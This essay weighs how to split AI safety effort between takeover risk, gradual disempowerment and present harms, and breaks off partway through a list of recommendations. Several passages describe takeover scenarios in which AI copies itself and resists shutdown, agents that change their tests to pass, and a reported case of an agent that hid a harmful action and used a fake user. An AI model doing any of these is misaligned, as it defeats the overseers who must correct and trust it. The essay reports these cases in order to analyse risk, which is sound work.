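# How to allocate safety effort between AI takeover, slower societal risks and present harms

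## The allocation question and its basic terms

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and the people who do it or fund it have to choose which harms to work on. For example, a foundation with $10 million to give away could fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It could fund work on keeping people economically and politically influential once machines do most jobs. Or it could pay lawyers and investigators to enforce the law against companies whose software already discriminates against job applicants.

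Governments are in the same position. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by experts from companies, universities and public bodies, states that governance resources and public attention are limited, so trade-offs between risks are necessary. Good trade-offs depend partly on how likely and how severe each risk is, and partly on how much difference another dollar or researcher would make.

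### Kinds of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

Loss of control, or AI takeover, means that advanced AI systems pursue goals people did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them. A system built to run a company's research might, for example, copy itself onto outside servers, earn money there and defeat every attempt to shut it down. Power concentration means that a small group of people uses AI to gain control over a state or over most of the world's resources. A president with an AI-run army, for instance, would no longer need soldiers willing to obey. Alignment is the main technical defence against takeover, but it does little against power concentration, because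 a perfectly obedient AI army would help a president seize power.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an existential catastrophe that comes as one large, abrupt event. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills the humans who might switch it off. An accumulative risk consists of many smaller AI-driven disruptions that weaken society until a shock causes collapse. For example, ten years of faked videos, cyberattacks and layoffs might leave courts, banks and elections so fragile that an ordinary financial crisis causes them to fail.

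Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them. It can happen without a takeover or a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues coined the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their example is a state funded by taxes on AI profits, which has little incentive to represent citizens because it no longer needs their labour. In the milder version they describe, the economy grows and people may even stay rich, but fewer and fewer decisions depend on what people want.

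Present harms are those that AI already causes or is plainly about to cause, such as discrimination, job loss, surveillance, military use and fraud. According to the World Internet Conference report, since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and get into people's accounts.

Present harms can be hard to separate from slow risks. The same report cites Bank of Korea research that found employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs. The bank could not distinguish AI's effect from other changes in hiring. If AI is a large part of the cause, the job losses are a present harm and could also be an early stage of gradual disempowerment.

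A slow process can still lead to an existential outcome, because what makes an outcome existential is that nobody can undo it. Some earlier writers did build suddenness into the idea. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why a slow loss of human influence might be irreversible. Even the worst regimes of the past relied on human workers and soldiers, which left people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually broke down. If AI did the work and the fighting, that limit would disappear, and this could happen without any single year looking like a disaster.

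### What there is to divide, and who divides it

Money is the easiest resource to move. Skilled people are much harder to move: a lawyer with ten years of discrimination cases behind her can't become a machine-learning researcher by the next grant round. Computing power matters a great deal for alignment experiments on large models and hardly at all for a lawsuit, so giving more of it to alignment takes almost nothing away from the lawyers. Political time is scarce because a legislature can pass only a limited number of AI laws in a session.

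Crowding out happens when effort or attention given to one problem reduces what another receives. This is unavoidable with a fixed budget, but whether it happens with public attention is disputed. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at the same time. They are surely right about worrying, but one problem could still take newspaper space or ministers' time from another.

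The parties who make these decisions also differ in what they can do. A foundation can pay for work that earns nobody a profit, and it can leave AI altogether. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 philosophy paper, points out that doubts about AI takeover affect more than the choice between distant and immediate AI harms, since they also make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. A laboratory can study its unreleased models, which no outsider can. A government can compel disclosure, levy fines and prosecute, and it owes protection to people whom AI is harming now. An individual mostly has a career to allocate, and its best use depends on that person's skills. The right allocation could therefore differ between parties, so that a labour inspector is right to ignore alignment even if a foundation is right to fund it.

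Decisions about safety effort often rest on something other than estimates of where it would do the most good. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI harms, lists legal obligations, the tangibility of a threat and the industry's influence over academic research among the likely reasons why companies and universities work on some dangers and neglect others. The paper leaves testing these factors to later work.

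### Why the worst risk may not be the best place for the next dollar

Most attempts to set priorities begin by ranking risks. The largest recent one is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralized power, and false information. They gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities if nobody adds new safeguards. The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a low threshold compared with extinction.

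Saeri and colleagues support such a ranking by citing ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises managers to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. This advice can mislead a funder who arrives after others have spent their money.

What matters to that funder is marginal value, the good done by one more unit of money or work, as opposed to the total or average good. Philanthropists often estimate it from three quantities:

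- Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem.
- Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives, or will receive before a solution is needed.

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The best people and the easiest projects get funded first, so each additional unit of effort on a problem usually achieves less than the one before.

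Suppose that solving problem A would do 1,000 units of good and solving problem B would do 300, and that the world spends $100 million a year on A and $5 million on B. Suppose also that the two are equally tractable, meaning that a 1% increase in spending on either problem solves another 0.02% of it. An extra $1 million raises spending on A by 1% and does 0.2 units of good. The same amount raises spending on B by 20%, which solves another 0.4% of the problem and does 1.2 units of good. The next million therefore does six times as much good on B, even though A is more than three times as important.

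B's advantage shrinks as it receives more money. Once B has $10 million, a further million does 0.6 units of good, and at $30 million it does 0.2, the same as for A. Total spending on A and B is then 100 to 30, the same as the ratio of their importance. Under these simplified assumptions, the proportional rule correctly describes how the whole world should end up dividing its money. It is bad advice for a single funder with $25 million, who would give about $19 million to A even though spending the full $25 million on B would do more good. Tractability can also reverse the result. If B were a tenth as tractable, the first million would do only 0.12 units of good there, and A would be the better choice.

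The Delphi results weakly suggest the same gap between how severe a risk is and how much effort can reduce it. The experts gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, but it was not among the five risks that stayed above 10% when they assumed pragmatic safeguards. Unemployment and inequality was among those five, although it was outside the top five for severity. These figures are averages of opinion, and the experts did not estimate what the safeguards would cost, so the figures do not give the marginal value of effort on each risk.

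Allocation depends partly on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will transform the world and are best given as a range of probabilities. Timelines affect leverage, the expected effect of one's work if a given scenario occurs, regardless of how likely that scenario is. A fifteen-year programme to rebuild labour institutions has almost no leverage if the transformation comes in three years, but may have a lot if it comes in thirty.

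Safety work can have two kinds of benefit. Takeover impact is the benefit of making AI takeover less likely, for instance by finding a way to detect a model that deceives its testers. Trajectory impact is the benefit of improving the future if no takeover happens, for instance through a law that stops a president from using automated police against opponents.

### How the dispute developed

The public dispute began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed hypothetical risks and ignored exploited workers, mass data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few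 hands.

A one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that addressing harms people already feel was also crucial, but the only AI risk in the statement itself was extinction. A Nature editorial the next month, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, objected that talk of AI doomsday fuels competition between nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) took the extinction warnings seriously and also wanted to discuss present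 harms.

Both camps had mostly treated "existential" and "social" risks as separate subjects. Keeping them separate became harder in 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues released their paper in January and Kasirzadeh published hers in a philosophy journal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups the two papers with two other works from 2025 as a new class of scenario, then criticises both papers. Whether or not that criticism is right, there was now a third position for people who feared a permanent loss but did not expect a sudden takeover.

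The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) links the alarm to July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails.

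The replies resembled those made in 2023. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) called the talk of extinction a convenient way to avoid known harms. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru said the companies were capturing their regulators. But some of the executives' fears are older than their companies. *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* (Wright, 2026) reports that Sam Altman predicted in June 2015, six months before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". That is evidence against the idea that he made up the danger to sell today's products, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

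Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk that guests made on one long-running podcast. On both extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but seldom about present facts. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the study concerns how dangerous AI is, which is only half of the allocation question.

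People answer that question in four ways. Some would concentrate on loss of control, because they think a takeover is likely, soon and permanent enough to outweigh the other problems. Others would work on the slow erosion of human influence, which they think could be just as permanent and which alignment alone would not prevent. A third group would put present harms first, because people are already suffering from them and the companies responsible can be held legally accountable. The rest would spread effort across many risks, arguing that nobody knows which forecast is right and that the first dollars spent on a neglected problem tend to do the most good.

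## The case for concentrating on loss of control

The case for putting most safety effort into preventing an AI takeover rests on four premises:

1. A takeover would be irreversible, so people could not learn from it and do better next time.
2. It may come soon.
3. Few people can work on preventing it.
4. If it happens, gains on every other problem are lost.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has a good reason to work on takeover now and leave other problems until people are safely in control. But some of the premises are much stronger than others.

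### Would a takeover be permanent?

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers most worried about AI takeover, defines it as a situation in which AI systems run things on Earth as humans do now (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A president who wanted to stop them would have no more chance than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that the survivors would have lost the power to decide their own future.

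Under that definition, a takeover is almost automatically irreversible. A real loss of control might not be so complete. A system that copies itself onto rented servers and steals money has escaped its owners, but the police and the hosting companies could still find the servers and switch them off.

The arguments that loss of control would be permanent depend on AI being far more capable than people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, notes that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano thinks a highly capable AI might resist a shutdown by recruiting human allies and leaving the public unsure whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing it (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). These are good reasons to expect loss of control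 to be permanent if it involves superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at every task. They are much weaker for today's systems, so the case for concentrating on loss of control depends heavily on how soon superintelligence arrives.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and he joined its nonprofit board in September 2026. Two months later he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

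His other estimates are lower because they allow for the possibility that developers or governments slow things down. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave a 4% risk over the next year and 15% over the next three. By 16 November he was telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. The one-year figure had more than doubled in under ten weeks. Christiano had said in September that his numbers were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model that gives stable estimates. Big revisions are reasonable when the evidence is changing fast, but they also show how little there is to constrain the estimate.

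As part of the new evidence, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His main near-term worry is the automation of AI research itself. Once AI systems do all the work of AI researchers, each improvement they find gives the laboratory more and better automated researchers, which then find further improvements. Christiano thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. In November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down.

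The feedback might also be too weak to overcome diminishing returns and limits on computing power. Christiano calls the evidence on this very uncertain, and he thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. Patel asked him why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled in speed, as the testing organisation METR found. Revenue depends on what customers can use today, so it's weak evidence about what is happening in the laboratories.

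### From high scores to a takeover

Fast progress would be less alarming if developers knew how to give AI the goals they intend. Christiano doubts that they do, because training rewards high scores rather than real help. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a programming agent's score depends on whether its code passes a set of tests. The agent can pass by fixing the fault or by changing the tests. If the grader can't tell the difference, training reinforces either behaviour.

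Researchers have long known that an AI agent can pursue reward at the expense of the result its designers wanted. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing agent that did this. Systems can now do more to raise their scores, and a capable enough agent might find that it scores highest by deceiving its supervisors or taking resources from them. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) shows that penalties don't remove the incentive as long as breaking a safety rule still scores higher on average than keeping it. For example, if breaking the rule adds four points to the expected score before penalties, and the agent has a one in ten chance of being caught and losing twenty, breaking it still raises the expected score by two points.

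Some of the evidence from 2026 supports the worry. Field reports Christiano's account of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude took a harmful action to complete its task. When a human got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and used a fake second user to make its request look reasonable. The July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also support it. Christiano told his Toronto audience that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, so reassuring test results are weaker evidence than they seem.

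Other evidence about current models is more reassuring. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger thought in late 2025 that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but was still very worried about future ones. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Subramani (2026) was about 90% confident that today's systems try to do a reasonable balance of what developers and users intend on the vast majority of requests. Even the Claude agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and cheating on a task is very different from wanting power for its own sake. One alarming test also doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

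So the incidents show that AI systems can deceive people and break rules to finish a job, but not that they have a lasting aim of displacing humans. Subramani still thinks the small minority of bad cases makes existential risk from misalignment more than 10% likely. In the same exchange, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about good behaviour would also be true of human slaves. It probably would, since slaves mostly obeyed their owners without sharing the owners' goals. A record of obedience is weak evidence of what someone would do once nobody could punish them.

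### Who can do the work

Alignment researchers have long claimed that few people can work on takeover. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that barely anyone is working on the core problem of how humans can supervise systems more capable than themselves. It says that most other alignment researchers do theory with little connection to real models or develop techniques that will predictably fail on superhuman ones. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critique from December 2024, blames the habit of choosing problems because they are easy, when solving the hard ones is what would help humanity survive.

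If these complaints are fair, very few people are doing useful work. But the complaints also give a funder reason to hesitate, since new recruits may drift towards the same easy problems. Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, so doubling the budget for approaches like these may not double the progress.

A talented machine-learning researcher has a strong reason to choose alignment, because few others have the skills to take her place. But security engineers and diplomats can do much of the work Christiano calls for, such as protecting laboratories' models from theft, helping developers get better at noticing when things are going wrong, and coordinating between governments. More people can therefore help than the premise of scarce skills implies, and a foundation without access to elite researchers still has work to fund.

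### What other work would lose

The most intuitive argument for dealing with takeover first is that keeping almost any other gain depends on humans staying in control. If a union wins its members a share of the profits from automation, and AI systems take control of the economy five years later, the agreement becomes worthless.

However, the argument applies only to benefits that people would have enjoyed after the takeover. If wages are higher for the five years before it, workers still benefit from the extra pay.

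A risk of takeover also reduces those later benefits only in proportion to its size. Let *p* be the probability of a takeover and *V* the value of the future without one, and assume for simplicity that a takeover leaves nothing of value. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *p*)*V*. If *p* is 15%, Christiano's September estimate over three years, work that improves *V* keeps 85% of its expected value, so the risk gives little reason to abandon that work.

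Under the same formula, lowering *p* by one percentage point adds 0.01*V*, while raising *V* by 1% adds 0.01(1 − *p*)*V*. The first gain is about 1.2 times as large as the second at a 15% risk and twice as large at a 50% risk, which is a real but not overwhelming advantage. Whether to concentrate on takeover therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to lower *p* by one percentage point compared with raising *V* by 1%, and the precondition argument has no bearing on that.

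The irreversibility of losing control is a stronger reason to prioritize it when the competing problem can be fixed later. A legislature can still ban a biased hiring system in 2035, although that won't help the people the system rejects before then. If humans lose control first, no legislature will be able to ban it. But this reasoning applies only to problems that people can fix later, and gradual disempowerment may not be one of them.

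### How small a risk is worth attention

A reader who thinks Christiano's numbers are far too high can still accept that takeover deserves serious work. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a response to the 2023 Nature editorial, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price defends the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

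Price's main example is the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. He suggests holding a technology that might threaten the whole species to the stricter standard of commercial aviation, which has very roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights.

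The estimates for AI far exceed that standard. Christiano's 4% for a single year is 400,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million. Even if his estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 400 times the limit.

Price also concludes that people who dismiss the danger bear a heavier burden of proof than people who warn of it. Criminal courts demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. With AI, the more serious mistake is to dismiss a danger that turns out to be real, so even experts need to be extremely confident before dismissing it. Since major figures in the field disagree, it's hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence.

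The usual objection is that this reasoning would let tiny probabilities of vast harm dominate every decision. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises a reward in exchange for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make handing it over look like a good bet. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general, but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

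He is right about the risk as a whole. A 4% chance of disaster, or even a 0.1% chance, is worth caring about without any exotic arithmetic. But the objection returns when someone has to decide on a single grant. If a $10 million grant lowers the chance of a takeover by one in a million, and a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, the grant saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at an excellent price of $1,250 each. If the true effect is one in a billion, the price is $1.25 million per life, and a good health charity would do far better. A funder can't run an experiment to find out which of these figures is right.

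Counting future generations makes this problem worse. A funder who assumes trillions of descendants can justify the grant at almost any effect size, as in Pascal's mugging. A funder can sensibly guard against this by checking whether the grant still looks good when only people alive today count, and whether anyone can explain how the work would lower the risk. Small effects aren't suspicious in themselves, since ten thousand grants that each lowered the risk by one in a million would together lower it by one percentage point.

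Price's rule is also about what to take seriously, and it leaves open how much of the budget to spend. He opposes concentrating on one kind of risk. He thinks good governance has to deal with both immediate and long-term dangers, and that ignoring either would make it less effective.

### Whether research on other problems can pay off in time

A more direct argument for concentrating on loss of control is that research on the other problems will come too late. Michael Dickens makes this argument in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), which lists eight problems that would remain even if AI systems did what people intend. They include misuse, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems, and moral error, the chance that humanity makes a terrible mistake about what is right.

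If AI transforms the world within a decade, Dickens expects research to solve few or none of these problems. Some resemble philosophical questions that have seen very little progress in 300 years. There are also eight of them, and he thinks failure on even one could be catastrophic. If researchers had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, their chance of solving all eight would be 1 in 256.

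In a longer review of AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens argues that there is little benefit in working on these problems now if advanced AI can help solve them, and little hope of solving them before it arrives if it can't. He concedes that work now might still be worthwhile if the transformation is far enough away for research to succeed, but close enough that the research has to start today. He considers this unlikely because it requires rather specific timing, but admits he didn't give it much thought.

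That gap is wider than he suggests. Forecasts of transformative AI spread over many years, so a programme that needs eight years has a fair chance of finishing in time even if the most likely date is sooner. Partial progress can also help. A half-finished plan for taxing AI profits would be useful to a government facing sudden mass unemployment, though half an answer to a question about consciousness might be useless. Responding to unemployment is also largely a matter of laws and budgets, so doubts about research don't apply to people who draft bills or bring lawsuits. One critic who commented on the post agreed that the community has plenty of researchers and too few people doing other things, but argued that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem humans could, which would make alignment the main task. It is disputed whether aligned AI would deal with the slower problems.

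The argument also weakens the case for alignment research. If any one of several failures is enough to ruin the future, solving alignment alone doesn't save it. Alignment is also a hard research problem with a deadline, and Dickens thinks companies will almost certainly fail to solve it. He therefore prefers pausing frontier AI development, which would allow more time for every problem at once. He doubts that a pause is achievable, and he worries that people might not use the extra time on problems most of them don't care about, such as the welfare of AI systems, but he doubts the alternatives even more.

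Christiano also wants to slow down, partly for a different reason. He thinks laboratories' security is so weak that a rival could steal their methods and race ahead just when the laboratories needed to stop. He would therefore have them stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Constantin reports that Christiano admits few people share this view. Some researchers object that safety work needs more advanced models to study. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that existing models already show plenty of worrying behaviour that nobody understands.

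### Betting on one story

The main criticism of concentrating on loss of control is that it makes the whole field depend on one account of how things go wrong. If that account is mistaken, thousands of people will have spent their careers defending against something that was never going to happen, while another danger grew. The account is also old. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano's supporters can say that events are catching up with his prediction, but a sceptic can reply that people who have believed an account for ten years tend to fit new events into it.

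People worried about takeover disagree about which kind of AI system poses the most risk. Subramani asked whether most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals or from systems that only rarely do. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt chose the consistent kind, while Subramani leaned towards the rare kind. The answer affects what to fund. Monitoring large numbers of ordinary interactions is a good way to catch rare misbehaviour, but it might find nothing in a system that hides its goals by behaving well until it is powerful enough to act on them.

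Defenders of concentration reply that slowing down helps whichever view of the risks is correct, because it gives people more time to find out. They add that preparing for an unlikely takeover would only waste money and delay some benefits of AI, whereas failing to prepare for a likely one would leave no chance to try again. This is a good argument for slowing AI, but a weaker one for technical research tailored to one kind of failure. It also depends on the neglected problems still being fixable when people discover the mistake.

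Dickens's recommendations focus less on loss of control than his argument does. He is "quite uncertain" about passing over most of the other problems, which he considers arguably as important as alignment and much more neglected. Two of the four projects he recommends most highly, talking to policymakers and drafting legislation, concern takeover and similar risks. The other two concern animals. He chose them because he found things people could do quickly, such as persuading companies to train their models to consider animal welfare.

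## The case for working on slow erosion of human influence

Concentrating on AI takeover makes the most sense if people can fix the other problems later. But they might never be able to reverse either the accumulating disruptions that Kasirzadeh thinks could end in collapse or the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### How small disruptions could add up to a collapse

The accumulative hypothesis starts with separate AI systems causing separate problems, such as bank fraud or faked political videos. A healthy society could recover from any one of these, but together they wear down what it needs in order to recover, such as public trust and household savings. The society then suffers a shock it could once have absorbed. Because power grids, markets and governments depend on one another, the failure of one overloads the rest, and they fail faster than anyone can repair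 them.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", short for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Political limits and corporate resistance to taxes have kept governments from paying an adequate basic income. Fake content is so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids and communications.

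In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

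Each step is believable, but the ending is weak because it requires the collapse to be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it can also help recovery, as international trade in vaccines helped most economies recover from COVID-19. *Why do we need social singularity?* finds that both slow accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. That assumption fits badly with this scenario, because continent-wide blackouts would also shut down data centres.

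Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects. She wants "equal attention" paid to how social risks compound into existential ones, and sees no inherent reason to think a gradual catastrophe less plausible than a sudden one. She proposes that governments combine central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings.

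A second route to catastrophe doesn't by itself justify giving both routes equal attention, since one could be much more likely than the other. Kasirzadeh leaves the simulations that might help settle this to later work. She also asks for research into how harms combine, not an equal budget for every social harm. Under her hypothesis, fixing a biased hiring system reduces existential risk only if the bias was helping to make society fragile. The hypothesis more directly supports work on resilience. For instance, backup power for hospitals would limit the damage from a blackout whether an AI-driven attack, a war or a solar storm caused it.

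### How people could lose influence without a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight, obey the law and pass on ideas, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it. AI could end it even if no AI system ever disobeys an order or seeks power.

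People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, which most of them earn by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved on to other jobs, but AI may eventually do those jobs too. Companies that insist on human oversight would then lose to faster rivals. People are also more expensive to employ, partly because employers owe them minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions. As workers come to expect automation, they have less reason to spend years learning a skill, which makes employers even more dependent on AI.

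In the mild version, people still live comfortably on dividends or state payments. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even as the economy booms. Some luxuries, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might stay cheap.

The severe version requires AI systems to end up with the money. A critique, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, points out that human shareholders would still own the machines and receive the profits, and that governments could heavily tax anything the AI systems earned for themselves. The end of wages would then make a small group of owners extremely rich without taking wealth away from humans as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues warn against relying on ownership, citing the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power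 to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were human too, so the example shows that owners can lose their position, not that machines will take it.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They compare a state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. With AI surveillance, a state might also stop protests before they begin. Elections could continue while AI systems draft laws too complex for voters or politicians to understand.

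The oil comparison is useful but incomplete. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens. If the same holds for AI revenue, countries have a good reason to strengthen their institutions before the money arrives.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and some spread even though they harm the people who hold them. That harm has always been limited, because an ideology that destroys its followers runs out of people to pass it on. If AI systems can create and repeat ideas by themselves, that limit disappears. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it,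 and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it is an early case of a cultural pattern that persists partly because machines reproduce it easily.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that losing this limit is a real danger, but expects consumers to push back, because people exploited by AI content would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing. This might work against an addiction that ruins someone's life within a year. It would work less well against a belief that does its holder no harm today, such as the belief that it doesn't matter what happens in twenty years.

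### How failure spreads from one institution to another

People usually rely on one institution to correct another. If automation destroys wages, for example, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone a monthly income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such a correction can shift the problem elsewhere. Citizens would have enough to eat, but they would depend on payments from a state that no longer depended on their taxes. The government could try to silence critics by threatening to stop their payments.

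The other obvious corrections have similar drawbacks. If the state polices AI-generated culture, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state also gives more control to anyone who can manipulate public opinion.

Those with power in one area can also use it to gain power in others. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence government policy and public attitudes. A company that makes money by replacing workers has a similar reason to lobby against limits on automation, and each success leaves it with more money for lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues show that such loops are possible, but not that they are stronger than the forces opposing them. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and a government that lets millions of them fall into poverty will probably lose the next election. The danger is that voters will react only after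 elections have come to have little effect on what governments do.

Gradual disempowerment needs no triggering shock and has no moment of collapse, unlike the scenario in the accumulative hypothesis. Work that prevents collapse could even make disempowerment worse. An automated state with reliable electricity, little crime and an obedient police force would be very resistant to collapse, but it would also be very hard for its citizens to change.

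*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way of getting it back. People delegate decisions to doctors and pilots without becoming powerless, because patients can switch doctors, and regulators can ground airlines. The share of decisions that AI makes is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless someone also checks whether people can still overrule or replace the systems.

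### The call to protect work

If human influence depends partly on human labour, protecting work is an obvious place to start. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of agency and economic dignity among workers. They worry that companies automate faster than society can adapt, that a few firms keep most of the gains, and that poorer countries come to depend on foreign AI. They also worry that students learn less when AI does their assignments, and that artists' work trains the systems that replace them. Their six recommendations are:

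- Governments should expand unemployment insurance, social safety nets and retraining.
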